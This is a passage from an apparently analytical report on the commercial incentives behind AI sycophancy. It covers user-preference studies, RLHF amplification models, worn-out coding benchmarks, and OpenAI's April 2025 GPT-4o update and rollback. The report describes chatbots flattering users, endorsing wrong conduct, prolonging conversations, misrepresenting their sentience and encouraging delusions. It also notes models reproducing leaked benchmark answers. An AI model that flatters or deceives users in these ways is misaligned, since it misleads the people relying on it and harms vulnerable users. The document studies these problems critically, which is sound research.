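The developer's return leaves out most of what other people gain. Suppose publishing the sycophancy score is worth $10 million to users and the public, because people choose better products and developers improve the worst ones. Much of the sales value and expected loss only moves money between companies, since a customer who leaves one developer usually goes to another. Without those two terms, the total benefit is about $10.4 million (1.2 + 10 − 0.8), yet the developer would lose $1.2 million by publishing. People who argue that developers underinvest in these evaluations are referring to this gap.

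The $10 million is invented, like the other figures, and it depends on publication having some effect. If users ignored the score and developers didn't change their products, the public would gain almost nothing, and a private test would be enough.

Coding tests also benefit customers, who can use them to choose a tool that works. But the developer already has enough reason to build one, so this wider benefit matters less to the decision. The benefit to the public is less clear, since these tests may also speed up the development of dangerous capabilities.

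### Measured and unmeasured work

The rule treats each test separately. But if a company can measure only one part of its work, rewarding that part may draw effort away from the rest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic account of this problem. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

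In a simple version of their model, a worker gives an amount of attention t₁ to a task that the employer can measure and t₂ to one that it cannot. The employer observes x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random error with variance σ², and pays αx + β. Here β is a fixed wage and α is the reward for each unit of measured performance. The worker chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximise

αt₁ + β − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rα²σ².

In this formula, C is the worker's personal cost of effort rather than the cost of a test, and r is the worker's aversion to risk. The last term is there because a worker who dislikes risk also dislikes pay that depends on luck. When the worker does some of both tasks, the best reward for the employer to offer is

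α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from a little more attention to the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. The subscripts on C mark second derivatives, so C₁₂ describes how attention to one task affects the cost of giving more to the other. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, C₁₂ is positive, and the formula subtracts the value of the unmeasured work that the reward displaces. If the tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative, and rewarding the measured task is worth more.

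Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a home contractor is an extreme case of this. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some attention to detail. An hour on either task is equally tiring. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then leads the contractor to spend every hour on finishing on time. With a fixed wage, the contractor is still willing to work up to a point and has no reason to favour either task, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible mixture. The fixed wage is best even if the contractor does not mind risk.

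In an AI laboratory, coding scores could correspond to punctuality, and candour towards users to attention to detail. If management rewards research teams for coding scores, the teams may do less work on sycophancy even if nobody decides to neglect it.

The comparison fits managers and their staff better than it fits the market and a developer. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer chooses the bonus rate α and can set it to zero if a bonus does too much damage. A manager can similarly decide not to base promotions on benchmark scores, but nobody can make customers and investors ignore those scores.

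A more serious problem is that the theory assumes the measure is missing, while a developer can decide to create one. The theory explains why a company without a sycophancy score might neglect sycophancy, but not why the company would fail to build the score. If managers care about both coding and reducing sycophancy, the theory implies that they have a reason to build it, because they could then reward coding with less fear that work on sycophancy would suffer.

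Several of the theory's assumptions also fit AI developers poorly. A developer can hire more people, so the total amount of attention is not fixed, and software built to run agents through coding tasks can also test how they behave. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that the version of their model in which hours are interchangeable between tasks excludes tasks that help each other in this way. Users can see some of an AI model's behaviour, so it can be measured, though badly. OpenAI and Anthropic publish behaviour tests, so the extreme prediction that developers will ignore behaviour is wrong.

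Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer with two workers may do best to give one the easily measured tasks, with strong rewards, and the other the hard-to-measure tasks, with weaker rewards. A separate alignment team roughly follows this pattern. But Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that some tasks, such as producing a lot and producing it well, cannot always be separated. Similarly, a language model's coding skill and its behaviour towards users are part of the same model. An alignment team can measure flattery without considering coding scores, but reducing it may require changes to training that other teams have to accept.

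### Worn-out benchmarks

If capability tests are so profitable, developers might be expected to have plenty of good ones. The recent history of coding benchmarks suggests otherwise.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 software problems and keeping 500. Scores on it became a standard part of model launches. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting them. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. For example, some tests required a function name that the instructions never mentioned.

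The 138 problems were a selection of hard cases, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. If no model could fairly solve those 82 and the rest were sound, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to show progress.

The answers had also leaked into training data. OpenAI had one of its models question three others, including one each from Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions. OpenAI compares this to giving students the questions and answers before an exam. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who did that in 1989 to improve her performance rating. The leak could have been unintentional, because the problems came from public code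 that many developers use for training.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, less than five months after making the recommendation, OpenAI withdrew it in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A month earlier, Rolfes had called SWE-bench Pro "the benchmark most correlated with real-world coding performance" in assessing Anthropic.

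OpenAI may have had a competitive motive for retiring both tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that a contaminated benchmark can inflate rivals' scores, and Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI on SWE-bench Pro when Rolfes wrote. But the independent tester Artificial Analysis had already dropped the second test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

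Because benchmarks wear out, the cost C in the decision rule recurs. For the second audit, five engineers reviewed each of 286 suspect tasks, or 1,430 reviews in all. The audit gave a reason to stop using the test but did not produce a replacement. OpenAI has since asked other people to build new coding benchmarks. That request weakens the claim that outsiders add little by building capability tests. Developers may have good private tests, but buyers can't use them to compare companies.

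Outsiders already do much of this work. Cognition built FrontierCode, the non-profit METR estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, and the research group Epoch AI built a benchmark of difficult mathematics. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, describes running that benchmark on every model with the same setup, which removes the kind of difference in test conditions seen in Anthropic's launch table. Testing at this level is expensive. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports a cost of $26.54 per task to run Fable on its index, where the model ranked first of 74.

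Public capability tests may also be undersupplied, because each company would benefit from a better shared test but would prefer someone else to pay for it. OpenAI paid to build SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic, Google and several Chinese developers then used it to advertise their own models. Outside funding can solve this problem, because developers want the results once the test exists. A developer may not want to publish its score on a sycophancy test, even if someone else pays for the test.

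## How user approval and engagement become revenue

Sycophancy earns a developer money only if users rate overly agreeable answers highly, they then return more often, and the extra use brings in revenue. Experiments have measured how agreement affects users' ratings. The evidence on return visits comes mostly from people saying what they would do, and it does not cover revenue.

### From agreement to approval

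*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) first measured how often 11 language models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, endorse what a user has done or plans to do. The models answered 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered on Reddit or in advice columns. GPT-4o labelled each answer as explicitly endorsing the user's action, explicitly not endorsing it, or neither. The score was the share of endorsements among the answers that took an explicit side.

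The headline result, published in the journal *Science*, was that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", but the figure is a difference in percentage points. People endorsed 39% of actions, so a relative increase of 49% would put the models at only about 58%. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same study, lists model scores from 77.2% to 94.3%. The average is 87%, which is about 48 points above the human rate and more than double it. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* repeats the 49% as a relative figure but correctly describes the individual models as 38 to 55 points above people.

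The size of the gap depends on excluding answers that took no explicit side, which made up 68% of the human answers and between 57% and 86% of each model's. The researchers left them out because annotators often disagreed on how to label them. If those answers are included, the preprint's figures give explicit endorsement rates of about 12% for people and 25% for the average model. The average model still endorses about twice as often as people do, but the gap falls to 13 points, and it disappears for two of the smaller models.

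The models also took the user's side when the user was probably wrong. In 2,000 Reddit posts, people had asked whether they had behaved badly, and other users had judged that they had. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The human rate was zero because the sample included only posts with that verdict. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about questionable conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

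Strangers on Reddit may be blunter than a friend or a paid adviser. Simanaitis Says (2026), a personal blog, quotes an exchange in *Science* in which a critic, Meng, observes that people are often sycophantic too. Cheng and her co-authors reply that any single human baseline is imperfect because users treat one chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either defended or criticised them. In one of these, the team also varied how warm and human the reply sounded. In the other, they told some participants that a person had written it. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table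 gives the effect of the sycophantic version on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Participant's rating | Imagined conflict, varied tone | Imagined conflict, varied source | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I am willing to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The response was of high quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| I would use this source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

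In relative terms, sycophancy raised perceived quality by 9–15%, trust by 6–9% and willingness to return by about 13%. It reduced willingness to repair the relationship by 10–28%. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. These effects persisted even when the reply had a neutral tone or people knew it came from an AI.

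The experiments compared two extremes. In the live chat, the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and another to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. They chose everyday conflicts in which either side might have a reasonable case, so the critical version was sometimes unfair. People who preferred the approving version to the critical one may not prefer flattery to balanced advice.

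In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and choose which they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, against the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to praise its objectivity.

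Users may reward flattery without recognising it. Participants in the *Science* study judged the sycophantic and critical AI to be equally objective (Stanford, 2026). The models rarely told users directly that they were right. When one user asked about pretending to a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, a model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". If users mistake flattery for neutral analysis, sycophancy is less likely than toxic output to cause the public embarrassment that gives developers a reason to test for it.

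### How approval enters training

A reward model can be trained on public votes as well as on the choices of paid raters. On Chatbot Arena, for example, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The votes rank the models, so a developer that wants a high rank has a reason to give voters answers they like.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such choices favour agreement. The researchers, who work or worked at Meta, used a language model to grade how far each response endorsed the user's claims. In three datasets, they then compared the response people preferred with the one people rejected.

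| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers writing as users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Public voters | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When two Arena responses differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time. Some of this preference is harmless, because users are often right and a good answer should then agree with them. But Arena voters also favoured agreement when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, choosing the more agreeable response 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred disagreement. A developer can therefore reduce the problem by changing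 whom it asks for feedback and how, which weakens the idea that human feedback inevitably produces flattery.

A slight preference for agreement can still have a large effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed a standard form of training that rewards preferred responses while limiting how far the model moves from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the trained model gives response y to prompt x with probability

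π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(βr(x, y)) / Z.

Here π₀ is the original model's probability, r is the reward, β sets how strongly training favours high rewards, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The resulting change in how often the model agrees with false claims is

change = Cov(A, exp(βr)) / Z,

where A is 1 if the response agrees and 0 if it does not, and Cov is the covariance across the original model's responses. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeable responses tend to carry a larger exp(βr). Training amplifies a preference already present in the reward.

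Suppose a model accepts a user's false claim 40% of the time, and raters prefer acceptance to correction in 55% of comparisons. In the usual reward model, this preference gives a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If all accepting responses earn one reward and all correcting responses another, training raises the acceptance rate to about 65% with β = 5 and to 83% with β = 10. If raters instead prefer correction in 55% of comparisons, training with β = 5 lowers the rate to about 20%. A modest change in raters' preferences could therefore reverse the effect of training, as proponents of outside evaluations hope.

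The original model's confidence matters too. If it had accepted the false claim 1% of the time, the same preference for agreement with β = 5 would have raised the rate to only 2.7%. By this reasoning, sycophancy should be worst on matters where the model's answers already varied. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried.

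Using language models as raters can create similar pressure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that might lead an automated judge to favour flattery. They then trained a small model with judges that emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasising these values produced about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement, while some randomly chosen values increased it and others reduced it. Replacing human raters with written criteria doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to flatter, because a criterion such as "be supportive" can also reward flattery.

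Companies have sometimes wanted a more flattering model. The Decoder reports that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, described a decision to train sycophantic behaviour after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities. OpenAI partly blamed its overly flattering GPT-4o update on giving too much weight to users' short-term feedback.

### Sycophancy without a reward for agreement

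Even if developers removed every preference for agreement from their training data, they might still have a reason to build sycophantic models. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Xiaoyu Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) derives such a reason from how users check answers. In its economic model, a company advertises its AI as highly reliable, but the AI is less reliable on the user's topic. The user doesn't know this and judges the AI by its answers. Users leave when they decide that the AI is worse than advertised, so the company wants each answer to look like one from an AI as good as advertised.

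In this situation, an AI can look more reliable by disagreeing with the user more than its evidence justifies. Suppose a user expects a tax refund of $1,000, and the AI finds evidence pointing to $2,000. If its evidence on tax is fairly weak, its honest estimate might be $1,500. An AI with much better evidence might say $1,900. The AI with weaker evidence can therefore look more reliable by exaggerating its estimate to, say, $1,700. The opposite distortion, an answer such as $1,250, is sycophantic because it is closer to the user's guess than the AI's evidence warrants.

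The company chooses a rule for turning the AI's honest estimates into answers. If t is the distance from the user's guess to the honest estimate, and r is the distance to the answer given, the best rule minimises

D(Q‖P) + D₀ · E[α(|r|)] + E[α(|r|)(r − t)²] / 2v.

Here α is the probability that the user checks the answer, and E denotes an average. The first term, which favours exaggeration, measures how much the AI's overall pattern of answers, Q, differs from the pattern P expected of an AI as good as advertised. In the second term, D₀ is the average damage to the AI's reputation when a user checks an honest answer. This damage occurs because a less reliable AI's estimates tend to be further from the truth. The third term is the extra damage when a check exposes a distortion, and v measures how far the truth typically lies from an answer of the advertised quality.

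If users check every answer with the same probability, the second term is constant and the company can't reduce it by changing its answers. Cheng and Reshidi prove that the company's best rule is then to exaggerate, but less when users check more often. But many people accept an answer they expected and look more closely at one that surprises them. The company can then avoid checks by moving answers towards the user's guess. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often, every best rule makes at least some answers sycophantic. Fully truthful reporting is never the best rule in this model, however users check.

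The theory also predicts that sycophancy will vary by topic. It should disappear where the AI is as reliable as advertised and where it has almost no information, and peak somewhere in between. Preference data alone would not obviously produce this pattern. Researchers could look for it by comparing sycophancy with accuracy across many subjects.

The paper has no data on what companies do, and assumes that a company knows how reliable its AI is on each topic and chooses a rule in advance. Such a rule could matter even if nobody plans it, because training that rewards a model for keeping users could arrive at it by trial and error. A behaviour evaluation would help by checking welcome answers as thoroughly as unwelcome ones. It would also need to detect exaggeration, because in this theory equal checking replaces sycophancy with exaggeration rather than truth.

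### From approval to return visits

The 13% increase in the *Science* study came from asking participants how likely they were to use the AI again for similar questions. They could say they were likely to without giving up a rival product or paying for another month. To measure retention, researchers would have to randomly assign some users to a less sycophantic product and record who was still using it weeks later. Developers can run such trials, but academics usually cannot.

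There is some evidence that flattery keeps its appeal with repeated use. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and had those with a chatbot discuss personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot consistently found it more helpful and felt better after talking to it. Their sense that it understood them grew during the study, and grew faster than with the neutral chatbot, even though neither chatbot remembered earlier conversations. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

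Novelty therefore doesn't seem to explain the appeal of flattery, at least over three weeks. But the researchers set the schedule, so the study cannot show whether participants would have returned on their own.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed real conversations of heavy users, who chatted as much as they chose. Some had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots in a few months. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. It was more than 50% longer after a chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. The analysis accounted for how far into the conversation each message came.

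This finding is based on observed engagement, and the behaviour it concerns is closer to engagement-seeking than to ordinary flattery. The direction of cause is unclear, because a user who is already attached to a chatbot is more likely both to encourage romantic messages and to keep talking. The heavy users in these logs also poorly represent the average customer.

The best evidence against a market for ever more flattery comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). The researchers gave 1,500 people a range of decisions, such as how to invest money or share it with a stranger, and let most of them consult a chatbot, which was either the ordinary version or one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less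 likely to want it for a later decision, from an average of 65%. The last result was only marginally significant, but participants had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers acted on some of their choices.

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for what the user was inclined to do than against it. But average sycophancy had not risen significantly since 2024. If companies were competing by flattering users more and more, newer models should have been more sycophantic.

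These results fit with those of Cheng and Ibrahim if people like some flattery but dislike any beyond that. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment was already sycophantic, and its makers may have settled near the level users prefer. The experiment didn't test a less sycophantic version, so it doesn't show whether a company would lose users by reducing flattery. The type of decision may also matter. Participants were less interested in consulting the AI about moral decisions than about those with a correct answer, whereas the other two studies dealt with personal conflicts and advice, where people may be more eager for support.

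A developer in this position has little reason to make its model more sycophantic, but may still be reluctant to measure flattery that its users like.

Some features that make a product convenient to return to may also increase sycophancy. Memory, for example, saves users from explaining themselves again. But when Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models. A developer that adds memory could make its model more sycophantic without noticing, unless it tests the model with memory switched on.

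### Advertising, subscriptions and business sales

How much a return visit is worth depends on how the developer charges. With advertising, each extra conversation is another chance to show an ad. Subscribers on a fixed monthly price pay the same however much they use the product, so their extra messages only add to the developer's computing costs. Business customers who pay by the token bring in more revenue the more they use, but they also have a reason to limit their spending.

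*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, March 2026) noted that OpenAI and Google had introduced advertisements into their generative AI products, while Anthropic remained ad-free. Its economic model compares the immediate return from a response with an advertisement, −κ + P · R, with the return from one without, −κ. Here κ is the cost of producing the response, P is the probability that the user engages with it, and R is the advertising revenue if they do. Responses without advertisements earn no immediate revenue, but they make users more likely to stay and eventually subscribe. The company should therefore show an advertisement only when the immediate revenue exceeds the future revenue it puts at risk.

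Zhang and colleagues found in simulations that heavy advertising earned more at first but lost users over time, and that removing the advertisements later did not fully repair the damage. Competition made advertising less attractive because dissatisfied users could leave. The same calculation applies to sycophancy, which the paper doesn't cover. A patient company facing competition should reduce flattery if it drives users away in the long run, but patience and competition make the problem worse if flattery keeps them.

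A subscription doesn't remove the incentive to flatter, because subscribers can cancel. Suppose a customer pays $20 a month and sends 300 messages that cost one cent each to answer, so the developer makes $17. If 6% of customers cancel each month, the average customer stays for about 17 months and brings in $283. A more flattering model raises usage to 400 messages, which reduces the monthly profit to $16. The effect on total profit depends on cancellations:

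| Monthly cancellation rate with more flattery | Average stay | Profit per customer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 months | $320 |
| 6% (unchanged) | 16.7 months | $267 |
| 7% | 14.3 months | $229 |

If the developer earned three cents a message from advertising instead of charging a subscription, the 100 extra messages would add $2 a month to profit even if cancellations did not change. Engagement raises advertising profit directly, but it raises subscription profit only if it helps to keep the customer. These figures are invented, but they show why a small change in cancellations matters so much, and none of the experiments on sycophancy measured such a change.

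By this reasoning, Anthropic's decision not to carry advertisements removes one reason to prolong conversations but leaves a reason to please subscribers. Developers that sell advertising have a stronger commercial reason to tolerate engagement-seeking, so it matters more that OpenAI's recent system cards don't include a direct test for it. The lack of a test isn't evidence that OpenAI trains its models to prolong conversations.

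### The commercial case for candour

A business can lose a great deal of money when a model wrongly agrees with its staff. Suppose a company asks a model to help with 200 financial forecasts a year, and 10% of them contain an error that would cost $50,000 if nobody caught it. A model that fails to mention 40% of these errors costs the company $400,000 a year, while one that fails to mention 10% costs $100,000. The company should be willing to pay up to $300,000 more a year for the second model, which is far more than an employee's enjoyment of compliments is probably worth.

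Sycophancy also makes a model's correct answers less valuable, because customers cannot tell whether the model agrees with them because they are right. Shapira and colleagues cite research on the extra human checking this requires, and other work in which systems that rarely challenged mistaken premises felt less trustworthy. A developer could gain an advantage by marketing its model as candid. It would need a credible behaviour evaluation to support that claim, because customers cannot easily tell from a short trial how often a model will fail to point out an error. A published sycophancy score would be as useful in its advertising as a coding score.

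Some evidence suggests that there would be customers for less sycophantic chatbots. When participants chose between three chatbots, 45% preferred the neutral or the challenging one, which is a large market for any company that serves it better than its rivals. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than the older GPT-4o. The newer model was more useful and enjoyable, and the preference for it did not depend on greater sycophancy. People also asked for AI help more often on decisions with a correct answer.

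This evidence does not show that buyers pay for candour. The participants were individuals choosing a chatbot for an experiment rather than businesses choosing a supplier. A rise in sales or renewals after a developer reduced sycophancy would be stronger evidence, particularly if the developer had changed little else. Developers may have such figures, but the published studies do not include them.

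The effect on trust depends on whether users notice the sycophancy. In the *Science* experiments, sycophancy increased trust. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy and found that only about 1.3% reported a trust problem, while about 10% expressed positive feelings about it. ChatGPT had convinced one user that a project would succeed, and the user later felt foolish for trusting it. People who post about sycophancy have already noticed it, so these figures are weak evidence about everyone else. Users can also come to regret an exchange after they have rated it. The Decoder mentions an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million conversations in which users at first rated some problematic exchanges positively.

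Customers may also have less reason to leave than the example of the forecasts suggests. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the ordinary chatbot, although sycophantic, made people's answers more accurate on tasks with a correct solution. It also brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, although most of the experts they surveyed had expected it to push them apart. Participants seemed to allow for some bias and still learn from the facts in the conversation. If a flattering model is still more useful than no model, customers will switch only if they can tell that a rival is better.

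In a large company, the person who uses the model is often not the one who pays for it. An employee might enjoy having their forecast praised while the company bears the cost of any error in it. The company may not find out, especially if it measures success by how many employees use the product. Cheng and Reshidi point out that if others blame a user only for departing from the accepted view, that user has good reason to check only the answers that contradict it. Such an employee would miss double-counted revenue in a forecast the model had approved. Developers therefore have the strongest commercial reason to make a model candid when the buyer tests it before signing and traces later losses back to what it told staff.

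Publishing scores could strengthen that case by making flattery easier to recognise. In their preprint, Cheng and colleagues suggest that people might stop preferring sycophantic AI once they recognise it, much as they lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. They did not test this, but an experiment could repeat the choice between sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots and show half the participants each chatbot's sycophancy score before they choose.

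## How OpenAI launched a sycophantic model in April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model praised users so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company had first tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it. OpenAI later explained its decision in some detail, and journalists interviewed dozens of its current and former staff, so the launch is the best-documented case of a developer choosing between users' approval of a model and a warning about its behaviour.

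### Which tests could stop a release

The main source on the review process is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post OpenAI published a week after the launch. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, staff tested many small training changes separately, combined them into one model and ran several kinds of checks on it.

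| Check | What it covered | Effect on a release |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Informed the decision |
| Spot checks, or "vibe checks" | Experts' impressions from talking to the model | Informed the decision |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Could block it |
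| Hallucination and deception evaluations | False or misleading answers | Mainly tracked progress |
| A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies, and usage | Informed the decision |
| Sycophancy evaluation | None at this stage | None |

OpenAI also tested its most advanced models for severe risks, such as helping with biological weapons, and had people attack the models to find weaknesses.

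The tests that could block a launch mostly covered harmful requests. They were unlikely to catch ChatGPT lavishly praising a flawed business plan, because a user who shares such a plan has asked for nothing harmful. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model reflects the user's manner or views back at them, but had not made this research part of the launch process.

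OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy, but it had no launch test to check whether a new model followed it. Its Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, says the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them", as Fortune reported during the rollback. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for OpenAI to deploy a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones the company wanted.

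### How the update became flattering

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score replies on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included more recent data and changes to memory. OpenAI concluded that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

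An invented example shows how harmless-looking changes can combine in this way. Suppose the overall reward for a flattering reply is 0.05 lower than for a candid one, and two changes to the training each raise it by 0.04. With either change alone, flattery still earns slightly less than candour, but with both it earns 0.03 more. In the model of training that Shapira and colleagues analysed, with β = 10, a chatbot that starts out flattering users 40% of the time would do so 29% of the time after training with neither change, 38% with one and 47% with both. Staff testing each change on its own would have seen the rise from 29% to 38% if they had a sycophancy score, but otherwise they would have seen only that users liked the result.

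OpenAI had also trained on users' choices long before April. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reprints a Wall Street Journal report on how the company trained GPT-4o. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two replies to the same message, and OpenAI trained the model on their preferences. Early versions that relied heavily on this method were not much better on internal tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, the public leaderboard also known as Chatbot Arena. According to people who worked on the model, engineers kept using the method for later updates even though some staff had warned that too much of it could make the model unsafe.

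### Why OpenAI launched it

ChatGPT's managers had adopted return visits as a measure of success over the previous two years, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial because researchers had cared about whether their demonstrations were impressive, not how many people used them. By April 2025, when Turley was overseeing the GPT-4o update, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure.

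An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This is often true, but OpenAI already had evidence that heavy use could be a bad sign. In late 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study does not prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more. But it was a reason not to treat every increase in use as an improvement.

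For the April update, engineers created many versions of GPT-4o and kept a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. They then tested these on some users. Users preferred the replies of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees.

The order of these steps probably favoured flattery. Once OpenAI had discarded the weaker versions, the rest may have differed little in intelligence or safety, so users' reactions would have had more influence on the choice. If users like flattery, a trial based on their reactions tends to select the most flattering version, even when nobody at the company wants it.

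Unlike the academic experiments on sycophancy, this trial recorded whether people came back. But the published accounts don't give the size of the increase or the length of the trial, and HH differed from earlier versions in other ways besides its flattery. The result is therefore good evidence that OpenAI had a commercial reason to prefer HH, but weaker evidence that flattery itself brought people back.

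Before the launch, Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also did a vibe check on HH. A member of the team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH had felt off because it was too eager to continue conversations and validate the user.

The accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if this discussion never became part of the formal review. The launch would be harder to excuse if the people who approved it knew about the channel, but neither account identifies them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists the approval process among its unanswered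 questions.

The accounts agree that OpenAI weighed favourable results from its tests and users against the experts' impressions, and chose to launch.

### The complaints and the rollback

Users complained at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI watched the reactions for two days. Late on Sunday 27 April, it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

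OpenAI reversed the update that had embarrassed it by returning to the previous version, GG, which dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back any further because GG had brought gains in maths, science and coding. The company therefore accepted some sycophancy to keep those gains.

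A version of GPT-4o remained the default until August. During those months, some people had long conversations in which ChatGPT encouraged their delusions. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine people who went to hospital and three who died. These cases cannot show how many of the crises would have happened anyway, or how many involved GG.

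### Metrics, vetoes and judgement

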